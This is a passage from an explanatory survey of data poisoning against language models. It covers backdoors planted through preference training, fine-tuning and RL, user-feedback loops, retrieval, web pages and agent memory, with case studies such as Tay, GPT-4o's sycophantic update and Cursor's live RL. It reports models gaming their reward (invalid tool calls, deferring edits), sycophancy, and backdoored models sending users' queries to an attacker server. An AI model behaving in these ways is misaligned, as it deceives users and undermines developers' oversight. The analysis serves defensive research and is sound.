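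Whether DPO or RLHF is easier to poison may depend on how much the attacker wants to change the model. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many poisoned pairs each method requires in a simplified model. Their results suggest that the further the attacker's target is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near that starting model compared with RLHF. An attacker who wants a drastic change might therefore find DPO harder to poison.

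DPO also trains only the gap in likelihood between two answers, so it can satisfy a poisoned pair by making the rejected answer very unlikely, without making the chosen one likely enough for the model to write it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), for example, two models trained with 10% of the pairs poisoned learned to prefer the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their responses to new requests.

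The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one test, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs to make models mention a certain name when the trigger appeared. Averaged over four names, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 in the most vulnerable. Larger models were more vulnerable in one family and less so in another. A variant of DPO designed to cope with noisy labels helped little, probably because deliberately false labels all push the model in the same direction, unlike random mistakes.

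Fu and colleagues also found that the number of mentions grows exponentially with the poison rate. For one brand in Llama 3 8B, mentions started at less than 0.1% of answers and multiplied by about four with each extra percentage point of poison. Fu and colleagues warn that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but this curve predicts almost no change at a poison rate of 0.1%.

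### Poison in both stages

These studies all examined how much damage an attack on preference training can do. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when someone has also poisoned the fine-tuning data. They used Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The attack again trained the models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the researchers judged the models' responses to 250 such requests.

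Fine-tuning on a set of 24,500 examples, about 90 of them poisoned, made the models comply with more than 90% of the requests containing the trigger and almost none without it. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then brought the attack success rate close to zero in every model. Even a developer who knew the trigger would have concluded from testing the finished model that the backdoor was gone.

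The results changed when the preference data contained poison as well:

| Fine-tuning data | Preference data | Attack success with DPO | Attack success with a reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | Near zero | Near zero |
| Clean | Poisoned | Low at small poison rates, high at larger ones | Near zero |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | High, with fewer poisoned pairs | High, except in the smallest model |

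Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because each attack looks negligible until someone tests the two together. The term describes the reward-model route well but overstates the need for both attacks in DPO, where poisoned preferences alone reached a 100% success rate once they made up 2% of the pairs. On the reward-model route, the smallest model resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned.

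*Best-of-Venom* helps explain the reward-model results. If only the fine-tuning data is poisoned, the reward model gives harmful answers low scores, and training suppresses them. If only the preference data is poisoned, the model almost never writes a harmful answer for the corrupted reward model to reward. If both are poisoned, the model writes harmful answers when the trigger appears, and the reward model gives them high scores.

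Rando and Tramèr's earlier attack succeeded with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, but Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning the same share had almost no effect by itself. Part of the explanation may be that Rando and Tramèr also put the poisoned data into fine-tuning, but they report that their attack works without this, so the conflict remains. Sanderson and colleagues' models had also trained on thousands of refusals, which may have made harmful answers too rare for a reward model to reinforce.

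Sanderson and colleagues take the combined result as proof that clean preference training had only "deactivated" the backdoor. Their main experiments can't establish that, because they did the clean and poisoned preference training in separate runs, so no run removed a backdoor and then restored it. They came closer to testing this in a three-stage experiment, which applied clean DPO after the poisoned fine-tuning and then used a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return, so the clean middle stage gave lasting protection in at least that case.

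The strong results also depend on the same attacker reaching both datasets, or on two attackers coordinating. When the researchers gave each stage a different trigger, as two unconnected attackers would, each trigger had its own effect but didn't strengthen the other. On the reward-model route, neither trigger had much effect.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each stage separately understates the risk, so developers need to assess the whole sequence. This is hard because the tester usually doesn't know the trigger. However, Zhang and colleagues proposed harmless test backdoors for pretraining, and a developer could extend these to several datasets at once.

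### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

Some training stages use no preference labels. When a model solves mathematics problems and a program checks the answers, an attacker has no labels to falsify, and Sanderson and colleagues consider such training essentially immune to preference poisoning. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes backdoors that can still enter through the training problems. Even clean reinforcement learning can make a backdoor planted earlier worse.

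Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to make the models send users' questions to a server controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of their responses, so a tester would probably have missed it. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean problems. The server returned correct answers, which earned more reward than the models' own attempts, so training reinforced this behaviour. The rate rose to 40–98% on problems like those in training and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones.

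The server could also influence what a model learned. When the server added a product recommendation to its answers, Qwen3-8B began to recommend that brand even in conversations where it never contacted the server. Mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68% on a set of 103 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation and described it as an attempt to make it advertise. But its safety training didn't stop it from sending out users' questions, which looked like ordinary tool use.

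Lai and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is hard to carry out. The attacker must poison an earlier stage and keep a server running throughout the training, and the developer must let the model connect to the internet. The backdoor stayed dormant when less of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Blocking outside connections during training would stop this version of the attack. The researchers recommend watching how models use tools during reinforcement learning and testing them again afterwards, because passing tests beforehand doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

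A later training stage's effect on a backdoor seems to depend on what that stage rewards. Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference data favoured harmless answers, which directly opposed the planted behaviour, and the backdoor disappeared. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the planted behaviour earned extra reward and grew. This would also explain why the backdoors in *Kerkoporta* and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived clean training that neither rewarded nor opposed the planted actions.

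*Thought-Transfer* (2026) shows that clean preference training doesn't always remove a poisoning attack. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on poisoned reasoning examples, then applied clean DPO with 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The attack success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model became worse at its legitimate tasks.

### Who could supply the false labels

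Nearly all of these experiments used small open models and public datasets, and all assumed that an attacker could alter the data. The attacker might be a rater, the publisher of a dataset, a company that supplies ratings, or an ordinary user if the developer trains on users' votes. None of the studies measured how often such an attacker could get enough false labels past a real developer's checks.

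The required shares can amount to many examples, since 5% of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs would be 13,000. The attacker's task would be much easier if a fixed number were enough, as Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have tested this properly for preference data. Rando and Tramèr found that training twice on data with 3% poison had less effect than training once on data with 5%. This weakly suggests that the share matters, though repeating the same examples isn't equivalent to adding new ones.

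Their attack also relied on the same rater writing the request and judging the answers, with nobody checking the labels. Anthropic had collected the public dataset this way. Giving the two jobs to different people would make the attack harder, because the person who adds the trigger could no longer choose the label.

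## Learning from users after deployment

Every user of a released chatbot both writes requests and judges the answers, and Rando and Tramèr's attack relied on this combination. If the developer trains on users' reactions, anyone with an account can supply preference data.

### How the feedback loop works

Suppose a cook asks the recipe assistant for a leek soup. The cook rates the answer thumbs up or thumbs down, or reacts in another way that software can record, such as saving the recipe or complaining. The developer converts the reaction into a number, the reward. After collecting many of these records, the developer adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely, tests the new checkpoint and releases it. The next cooks then react to the new checkpoint's answers.

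Let θₜ be the model's parameters in round *t*, and Dₜ the data from that round. Then:

Dₜ = users' requests, answers from the model with parameters θₜ, and rewards from users' reactions

θₜ₊₁ = Train(θₜ, Dₜ)

When a model learns from users after deployment, its own answers become part of its next training set, whereas a pretraining corpus exists before the model that trains on it. Answers that users like become more common and get more reactions, but users can't react to answers the model has stopped giving, even ones that some of them would have liked.

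A small bias can therefore grow. Suppose the developer uses the rule from preference training, reward minus a penalty for drift, and measures the drift from the latest checkpoint. The exact solution changes the odds of turnip soup over potato soup as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((*r*(turnip) − *r*(potato)) / β)

If that factor is 2 and 1% of the soups contain turnips at the start, about 56% contain them after seven rounds. If the developer instead restarted from the original model each round, with the same difference in reward, the figure would stay at about 2%. These numbers are illustrative, because real training only approximates this rule and developers usually combine several rewards.

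The loop is in some ways easier to attack than the earlier stages. An attacker needs only an account, and doesn't have to get text past a web filter or be hired as a rater. Someone who plants text on a web page may wait a year without learning whether any model trained on it, but a user can question each new checkpoint, see whether anything has changed, and adjust. Frequent releases also leave the developer little time to inspect the data. However, the developer can monitor the loop too, and going back to the previous checkpoint takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

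### What Tay learned and what it repeated

In NIST's example of data poisoning, someone slips inappropriate language into a chatbot's conversation records so often that the chatbot treats it as normal speech.

In the popular account, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, gave it the persona of an American teenager, and told people that it would get smarter as they talked to it. Users of the message board 4chan and others tried to provoke it. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, some racist or sexist, and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

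Much of the abuse involved no learning. Tay had a command that made it repeat whatever a user typed, and The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) traced many of the worst tweets to it. Other tweets came unprompted, such as one that brought up Hitler when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. The Verge took such remarks as a sign that some of the abuse was "sinking in", but they could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay.

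Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, went through the 4chan threads and reported that users provoked Tay for almost six hours without corrupting it, until one of them discovered the command. The blog first claimed that the repeated text had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after a search for examples found none. Its author had no access to Tay's code, however, and acknowledged that the account might be wrong.

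MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the opposite account. According to its record of the incident, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, repeated abuse skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then directed that abuse at innocent users. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the training records that could show which account is correct. The incident is weak evidence that users can poison a model within hours, though it is good evidence that they can embarrass its developer that quickly.

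A less famous case fits the definition of poisoning better, if the story is accurate. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose own chatbot turned racist a day or two after its launch. The developer found in the logs that one hostile user had taught it the racist language. Months later, after many conversations with other people, the bot still occasionally said something racist. In 2023, *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* studied how hard such an attack is on chatbots that train on their own conversations.

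### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, although no attacker was involved. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to existing rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update also changed the use of memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the votes probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy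 in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed, so the effect of the votes alone is uncertain.

The update did well on OpenAI's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and trusted the positive results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same signal the model had just been trained to increase, so a model that wins votes through flattery will do well in such a trial too.

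OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored it for two days. On Sunday night it tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements looked good.

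This wasn't data poisoning, because nobody set out to corrupt the model. But it shows that ordinary votes can help to shift a widely used model in ways the developer's tests miss. OpenAI noticed the shift within days because it affected conversations on many subjects. A behaviour planted on one narrow subject could take much longer to find.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has updated its model far more often.

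It started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

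0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took between one and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Acceptance is only a stand-in for quality, though. A flawed suggestion that the programmer accepts without noticing the flaw earns as much as a good one.

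Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each round turns billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards, adjusts the parameters and runs the new checkpoint through automatic tests. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

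In trials with users, the method modestly improved Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in the programmers' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

They also describe two ways Composer gamed its reward. The model calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and training originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. The team fixed this by including invalid calls as bad examples.

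The other loophole was harder to see. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are often useful, so a reader might have noticed nothing wrong in any single conversation, but the share of responses with edits kept falling. The team caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. They don't explain how they discovered the broken calls.

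Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't, so each attempt to game the reward amounts to "a bug report". This argument is convincing for accidents, but it assumes that users want the model to work well. The post doesn't discuss malicious users, who might approve of bad code.

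The large amount of data in each round should limit any single user's influence. But Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would leave fewer people to outweigh a bad contributor.

Careful review is also difficult at this speed because training of this kind works best on answers from the current checkpoint. Data from an older checkpoint increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor spent several days checking data before training on it, much of the data would be out of date. A five-hour cycle could produce nine more checkpoints in the two days that OpenAI spent monitoring its GPT-4o update.

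### Who supplies the data now

No public statement seems to confirm whether Cursor still uses this five-hour training cycle. Cursor attributed the improvements in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods, and announced a further model with SpaceXAI. In April, SpaceX had obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. By early November, Cursor was demonstrating its editor mainly with Grok 4.7 on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*.

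Cursor's terms still allow it to train on users' prompts, code and actions in the editor if they leave Privacy Mode off, according to the wording that ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, recorded in September 2026. In its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor promises not to train on customers' data if they turn Privacy Mode on.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) likewise announced that from 24 April the company would train models on what individual users type into its coding assistant, Copilot, and on what they get back, unless they opt out. The change applies to the free plan and two paid plans, but not to the business plans.

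These choices protect users' privacy but do little to protect the model, because an attacker can leave training switched on. GitHub trains on data from some accounts, including free ones, which are usually the easiest to open. A company that keeps its own data out may still use a model trained on strangers' data. Even when a user allows training, a given conversation may not be used, and if it is, it may not affect a model within hours.

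### What an ordinary user's votes can do

Hardly anyone outside these companies can test their feedback loops, so the best evidence comes from a simulation in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists three reasons why developers have considered user feedback fairly safe. First, the votes of many honest users should dilute those of a malicious one. Second, researchers have often described preference training as shallow, affecting a model's tone and refusals but not its knowledge. Third, users can only vote on text the model has written, so they can't write the training examples.

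The researchers, from MIT and IBM, simulated an attacker with an ordinary account. The attacker writes requests that the model will sometimes answer with a false claim or insecure code, and votes for those answers. The researchers mixed the resulting records with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the mix. They also checked the results on a second model of the same size.

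Most of the experiments used a method called KTO, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't need pairs of answers. For each answer, training minimises

1 − σ(*f*β(*r* − *z*)), where *r* = log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and *z* measures how far the model has shifted overall from its starting point. A thumbs up therefore trains the model to make that answer more likely than it was at the start, by more than this overall shift.

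For comparison, the researchers also gave an attacker privileged access, meaning the power to put chosen requests and answers straight into the training data. The percentages in the table count one response per question:

| Test after training | Poisoned records | Ordinary user | Privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, choice between two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, depending on the type of request | 97% |
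| Invented facts, open question | 200 of 2,000 | Model returned to its original answers | 93% |
| False facts, open question | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% | No comparable figure |
| False financial news, choice between two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% | No comparable figure |
| Insecure code, choice between two answers | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | No comparable figure |
| Insecure code, open task | 200 of 2,000 | 60% | No comparable figure |

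Adding clean feedback gave little protection against the false financial news when researchers varied the amounts of poisoned and clean feedback. With about 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any poisoning. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the data. This is the closest thing so far to a test of which of the two matters in preference data.

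This result is consistent with the finding by Yang and colleagues that more honest labels make a preference harder to reverse. Their honest labels concerned the same choice as the false ones, while the clean feedback here was about other subjects, so almost none of it opposed the false headline. A service with many honest users asking about the same subject might be better protected.

With privileged access, preference training planted invented facts that the model stated when asked an open question. An ordinary user's votes had a shallower effect, mostly changing which of two offered answers the model picked. That change was large, since the model chose the invented fact 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterward. But in open questions about invented facts or financial news, up to 2,000 poisoned records made no clear difference. The 16% result came from a preliminary test in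 which half of all the feedback was malicious.

The paper's conclusion that preference training can make "durable knowledge-level updates" is therefore right for attackers with privileged access but too strong for users who can only cast ordinary votes. Insecure code is the more worrying result, because it appeared in 60% of the solutions to open tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it something that contradicts what it knows. That seems plausible, since most models have seen plenty of insecure code. But when the model chose between two programs, it picked the insecure one only 53% of the time, which hardly supports their claim that it "systematically prefers" insecure code.

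The attacker's lack of control over the text helped the defender only partly. Zephyr included the attacker's chosen content in 68% of its responses to the special requests, the second small model in about 47%, and GPT-5 in 43%. So an attacker can get such answers to vote on even from a much stronger model. The researchers used GPT-5 only to check this step and didn't train it. The gap between 97% and 51–65% suggests that writing the examples directly still gives an attacker a considerable advantage.

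General ability barely changed. With privileged access, the score on a short test of general knowledge went from 63.2% to 62.9%.

When the researchers repeated the invented-facts test with DPO, the false choice appeared in about 11% of cases relative to the original model, and false statements appeared in 5% of open answers. The researchers called the effects comparable to those in the first test, but they seem weaker. A developer who uses DPO might therefore face much less risk from this attack, although one small experiment can't establish that.

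The main test also assumed that 10% of all feedback came from the attacker, a large share for a popular service. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers couldn't evaluate the safeguards of commercial systems. They trained the models on previously collected feedback rather than in a live loop, so the study doesn't measure what happens when an attacker responds to successive releases.

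### Repeated attacks in theory

A model that trains on one dataset after another is doing what researchers call continual learning. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied when such a model can still approach the best available solution although someone keeps poisoning its data. They examined methods that learn from each new dataset while limiting how far the model moves:

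*w*ₜ = the *w* that minimises (average error on dataset *t*) + ½‖*w* − *w*ₜ₋₁‖²

In the full version, the last term includes a matrix, chosen by the defender, that makes some directions harder to change than others. The attacker chooses the poison.

A running average gives a simple picture of their results. Suppose the recipe assistant estimates how much salt people like by averaging *T* rounds of feedback, and an attacker corrupts *K* of those rounds. If the attacker pushes the answer in the same direction by an amount δ each time, the final error is

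*K*δ / *T*

If the attacker instead adds random noise with an average of zero and an average square of *M*, the expected squared error is

*KM* / *T*²

If the attacker corrupts 10% of the rounds for as long as the system runs, a consistent push leaves a permanent error of 0.1δ. Noise leaves a squared error of 0.1*M*/*T*, which shrinks to zero unless the noise grows as fast as the number of rounds. If the attacker corrupts only three rounds, the damage also fades, unless the amounts are so extreme that even one bad round matters. The defender then has to recognise and reject that round.

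Hu and Duan prove corresponding results for their more general setting:

| How often the attacker acts | Size of each change | Kind of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a constant share of rounds | Limited | Consistent push | No general guarantee is possible |
| In a constant share of rounds | Unlimited | Push or random noise | No general guarantee is possible |
| In a fixed number of rounds | Unlimited | Push or random noise | Model recovers if the defender detects the attacks |
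| In a constant share of rounds | Limited | Random noise | Model recovers, and a suitable matrix speeds this up |

Detection is hard because a large change to the model may mean either that the latest data is poisoned or that clean data is correcting the effects of earlier poison. Hu and Duan's detector compares two successive changes in a way that cancels out the influence of older rounds. If it finds an attack, the system leaves the model unchanged.

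The top row of the table is the most relevant to user feedback. Attackers who vote the same way every day push the model slightly but consistently in one direction, and the developer may be unable to tell them from people whose tastes have changed by looking at the votes alone. In the GPT-4o case, users' general liking for agreement had a similar effect without an attacker.

Hu and Duan prove that in some cases no method of the kind they studied can guarantee recovery from such attacks, which is a narrower claim than their summary that "no defense succeeds." The theorem doesn't cover methods that keep and reuse old data, or a developer who checks the model against trusted information from outside the loop. They also assume an attacker who knows the model's current state and its data, which an ordinary user doesn't, and who wants to make the model worse overall rather than plant a backdoor.

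### When outputs return as training data

A model's answers can also return to training data through the web. People post them on forums, publish articles drafted by the model, and put its code in public repositories. Crawlers copy some of this material, which may then enter the pretraining data of new models, including those of other companies. This loop takes months or years, which leaves more time for review. However, no single developer controls it, and the text often has no record of which model wrote it.

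Poison with a trigger should seldom spread this way, because most published answers come from conversations that don't contain the trigger. A false claim or slanted preference without a trigger is more likely to spread, because it can appear in answers to ordinary questions. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned documents, plain claims about companies and products also survived far more often than strange-looking text did. Insecure code could spread too, if programmers publish it with the rest of their work without noticing that it's insecure.

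Whether a false claim grows or fades depends on how often models repeat it. Let *q* be the share of text on some subject that contains the claim, and *h* the share in text that people write. Models write a share *s* of the new text, and repeat the claim *g* times as often as it occurred in their training data. If each new model trains only on new text, then

next *q* = (1 − *s*)*h* + *sgq*

When *sg* is below 1, the share settles at (1 − *s*)*h* / (1 − *sg*). If models write half of the new text (*s* = 0.5) and repeat the claim as often as they encountered it (*g* = 1), the share settles at *h*, the same as without them. If they repeat it 1.5 times as often (*g* = 1.5), it settles at twice *h*. Nobody seems to have measured *g* for a planted claim, and filters and corrections would lower it, so we can't use this calculation to predict how serious the problem is.

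A model's output can stay online after the model is withdrawn. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o within about a day, but crawlers could still find any answers that users had already published. Some traits might also pass to later models through text that looks unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when a student model was trained on the output of a teacher model with the same base model. But each student learned from only one teacher, while a web crawl mixes the work of many models and people, so the effect there is probably much weaker.

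## Memory, retrieval and learning within a session

A deployed assistant can also change within minutes, without a new training run. It may store notes about a user, look up documents in an index, or adjust a small set of parameters during a conversation. The recipe assistant might start recommending turnips because someone got it to save a note that the user loves them, or because someone added a page praising turnips to the collection it searches. If it learns from messages as they arrive, it could also learn to recommend turnips from the conversation itself.

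| What changes | Whom it affects | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in memory | Usually one user, but everyone who uses the memory if it is shared | Until someone deletes or corrects the note | Delete the note |
| Documents in an index | Anyone whose question brings up the document | Until someone removes the document | Remove it from the index; on the open web, block the page or ask its host to take it down |
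| Parameters adjusted during a conversation | The user in that conversation | Until the conversation ends, if the service then discards the adjustment | Discard the adjusted parameters |

### Poisoned documents

Software for retrieval-augmented generation typically turns the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's and passes their text to the model, which writes an answer. Anyone who can add a document to the collection may be able to change the answers that depend on it.

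PoisonedRAG, the first systematic attack of this kind, produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question. However, *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) points out that the system retrieved only five passages at a time. The planted passages could fill all five places, leaving the model with no conflicting evidence.

Korn tested four designs, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 factual questions, with one planted document per question. The simplest design retrieves ten passages and answers in one step. It gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the poisoning. The rate was 24.4% for the most resistant design, in which the model writes small programs to search and compare a larger body of text on the subject. Both designs answered about 92% of the questions correctly without poison. Korn's version of a third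 design, in which copies of the model debate the documents, failed to answer 41% of the questions even without poison.

Some of the resistant design's advantage may come from reading more genuine text. Korn also kept only questions for which the search had found a correct source, so the results don't cover subjects with few good sources. Those are the subjects on which chatbots cited the Pravda network.

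When an assistant searches the open web, it can retrieve pages written by strangers. In March 2026, China Central Television reported on businesses that posted fake reviews and could get an invented brand into Chinese assistants' top recommendations within hours. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured how often this works once a search has found the fake pages. They saved copies of real search results for 225 products, replaced real brands with invented ones in the copies, and asked each of 12 models for recommendations once per product. With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases. A single altered page at the top of the results misled the most vulnerable models in 27% of cases, but the same page lower down had almost no effect.

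The models did better where they already knew the market. On average, they recommended invented restaurants and other places to eat in 82% of cases and invented phones and computers in 23%. Extra reasoning raised the rate by 9 and 18 percentage points in two models that Luo and Chen tested with and without it. Telling models to be sceptical also raised the rate, by 24 points on average in the commercial ones. Ranking pages by credibility helped every model but removed only about a sixth of the fake recommendations.

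These figures depend on the attacker's pages already ranking near the top, which is hard to achieve on a competitive subject. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, examined whether an attacker could instead use pages that already rank well. Deep-research agents run many searches and combine the results into a report, but the three open agents in the study kept returning to the same Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and other pages that the public can edit. Such pages made up 17% to 23% of everything the agents retrieved.

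The researchers altered search results only inside their own test system. With planted text on one page, the search returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, the report mentioned the planted name 38% to 51% of the time. These figures imply that about 22% to 39% of all reports would contain the name. The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without altering real pages, but they found that 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to pages of this kind.

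After an early version of the study became public, several online communities, including a Reddit forum on medical supplements, reported that people were planting text to influence AI answers. They changed their moderation practices in response. Their accounts show that people are trying this, but not how often it works. Excluding all publicly editable pages stops the attack but makes the agents' reports worse.

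### Why filters look better than they are

Many proposed defences check each retrieved document before the model reads it, and their developers often report near-perfect detection. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations and found that at least 13 used test poison with a telltale feature left over from how researchers had made it, so a filter could score well by spotting that feature. When Kumar and Sahaym removed one such feature from the poisoned passages, their copy of a published filter missed 76% of them, up from 19%. The search still retrieved 93% of the altered passages, so they remained a threat.

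The usual way of reporting results can hide such failures. A filter gives each document a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise its performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In one test, Kumar and Sahaym's own filter kept an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents. The poisoned documents mostly still scored higher than the clean ones, but nearly all had fallen below the threshold.

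Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms cut the share missed to 32%. But a developer would first have to notice the problem, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-alarm rate at the threshold the filter would use in practice.

### Planted memories

An assistant's memory is harder for an outsider to reach than a web page, because the outsider must get the assistant to write to it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four occasions on which agents write to long-term memory: when they are explicitly asked to remember something, when they follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems important, when they condense a long conversation into notes, and when they turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Current agents cannot reliably track where a note came from, so the model may later give a sentence from a stranger's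 web page the same weight as something the user told it.

Dash and colleagues tested two open agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases in which outside material contained planted content. They checked whether the agent stored the content, then started a new session to see whether it affected the agent's behaviour. The table counts one result per case, and the last row comes from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results:

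| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the planted content | 34% | 67% |
| Stored content affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both steps succeeded | About 5% | About 43% |

Hermes saves notes more readily than OpenClaw and loads them at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search. The features that help an agent remember what a user wants therefore also make it easier to poison. Both agents used the same model, and the researchers often supplied the planted content directly instead of having the agent fetch it, so the rates could differ in real use.

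Filters for prompt injection caught only some of the attacks. The best one caught 68%, with 1% false alarms. It caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or other obvious signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Dash and colleagues recommend strictly limiting what an agent may store, recording each note's source, and checking new notes before the agent uses them. They also warn that an agent that keeps refining its procedures can build later versions around a planted step, so deleting the original text might not be enough.

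Other estimates vary widely. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of answers towards the attacker's target across ten agents, and cleaning the memory reduced this to 27%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that looks up hospital records, using 50 versions of an attack meant to make it confuse two patients. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a small Llama model. With six genuine entries already stored, the rates fell to 7% and 0%.

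The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. When the GPT-4o-mini agent looked for relevant notes, it usually retrieved genuine entries instead of the false ones. The Llama model nearly always accepted the false entries but followed the genuine examples anyway. Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, so this is weak evidence about hospital systems in general. But it suggests that experiments with an empty memory exaggerate the danger to an assistant that someone has used for months. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack on similar grounds, because it worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

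In the hospital example, all the doctors and nurses share one memory, so a false entry from one account could mislead the whole staff.

### Companies that planted recommendations

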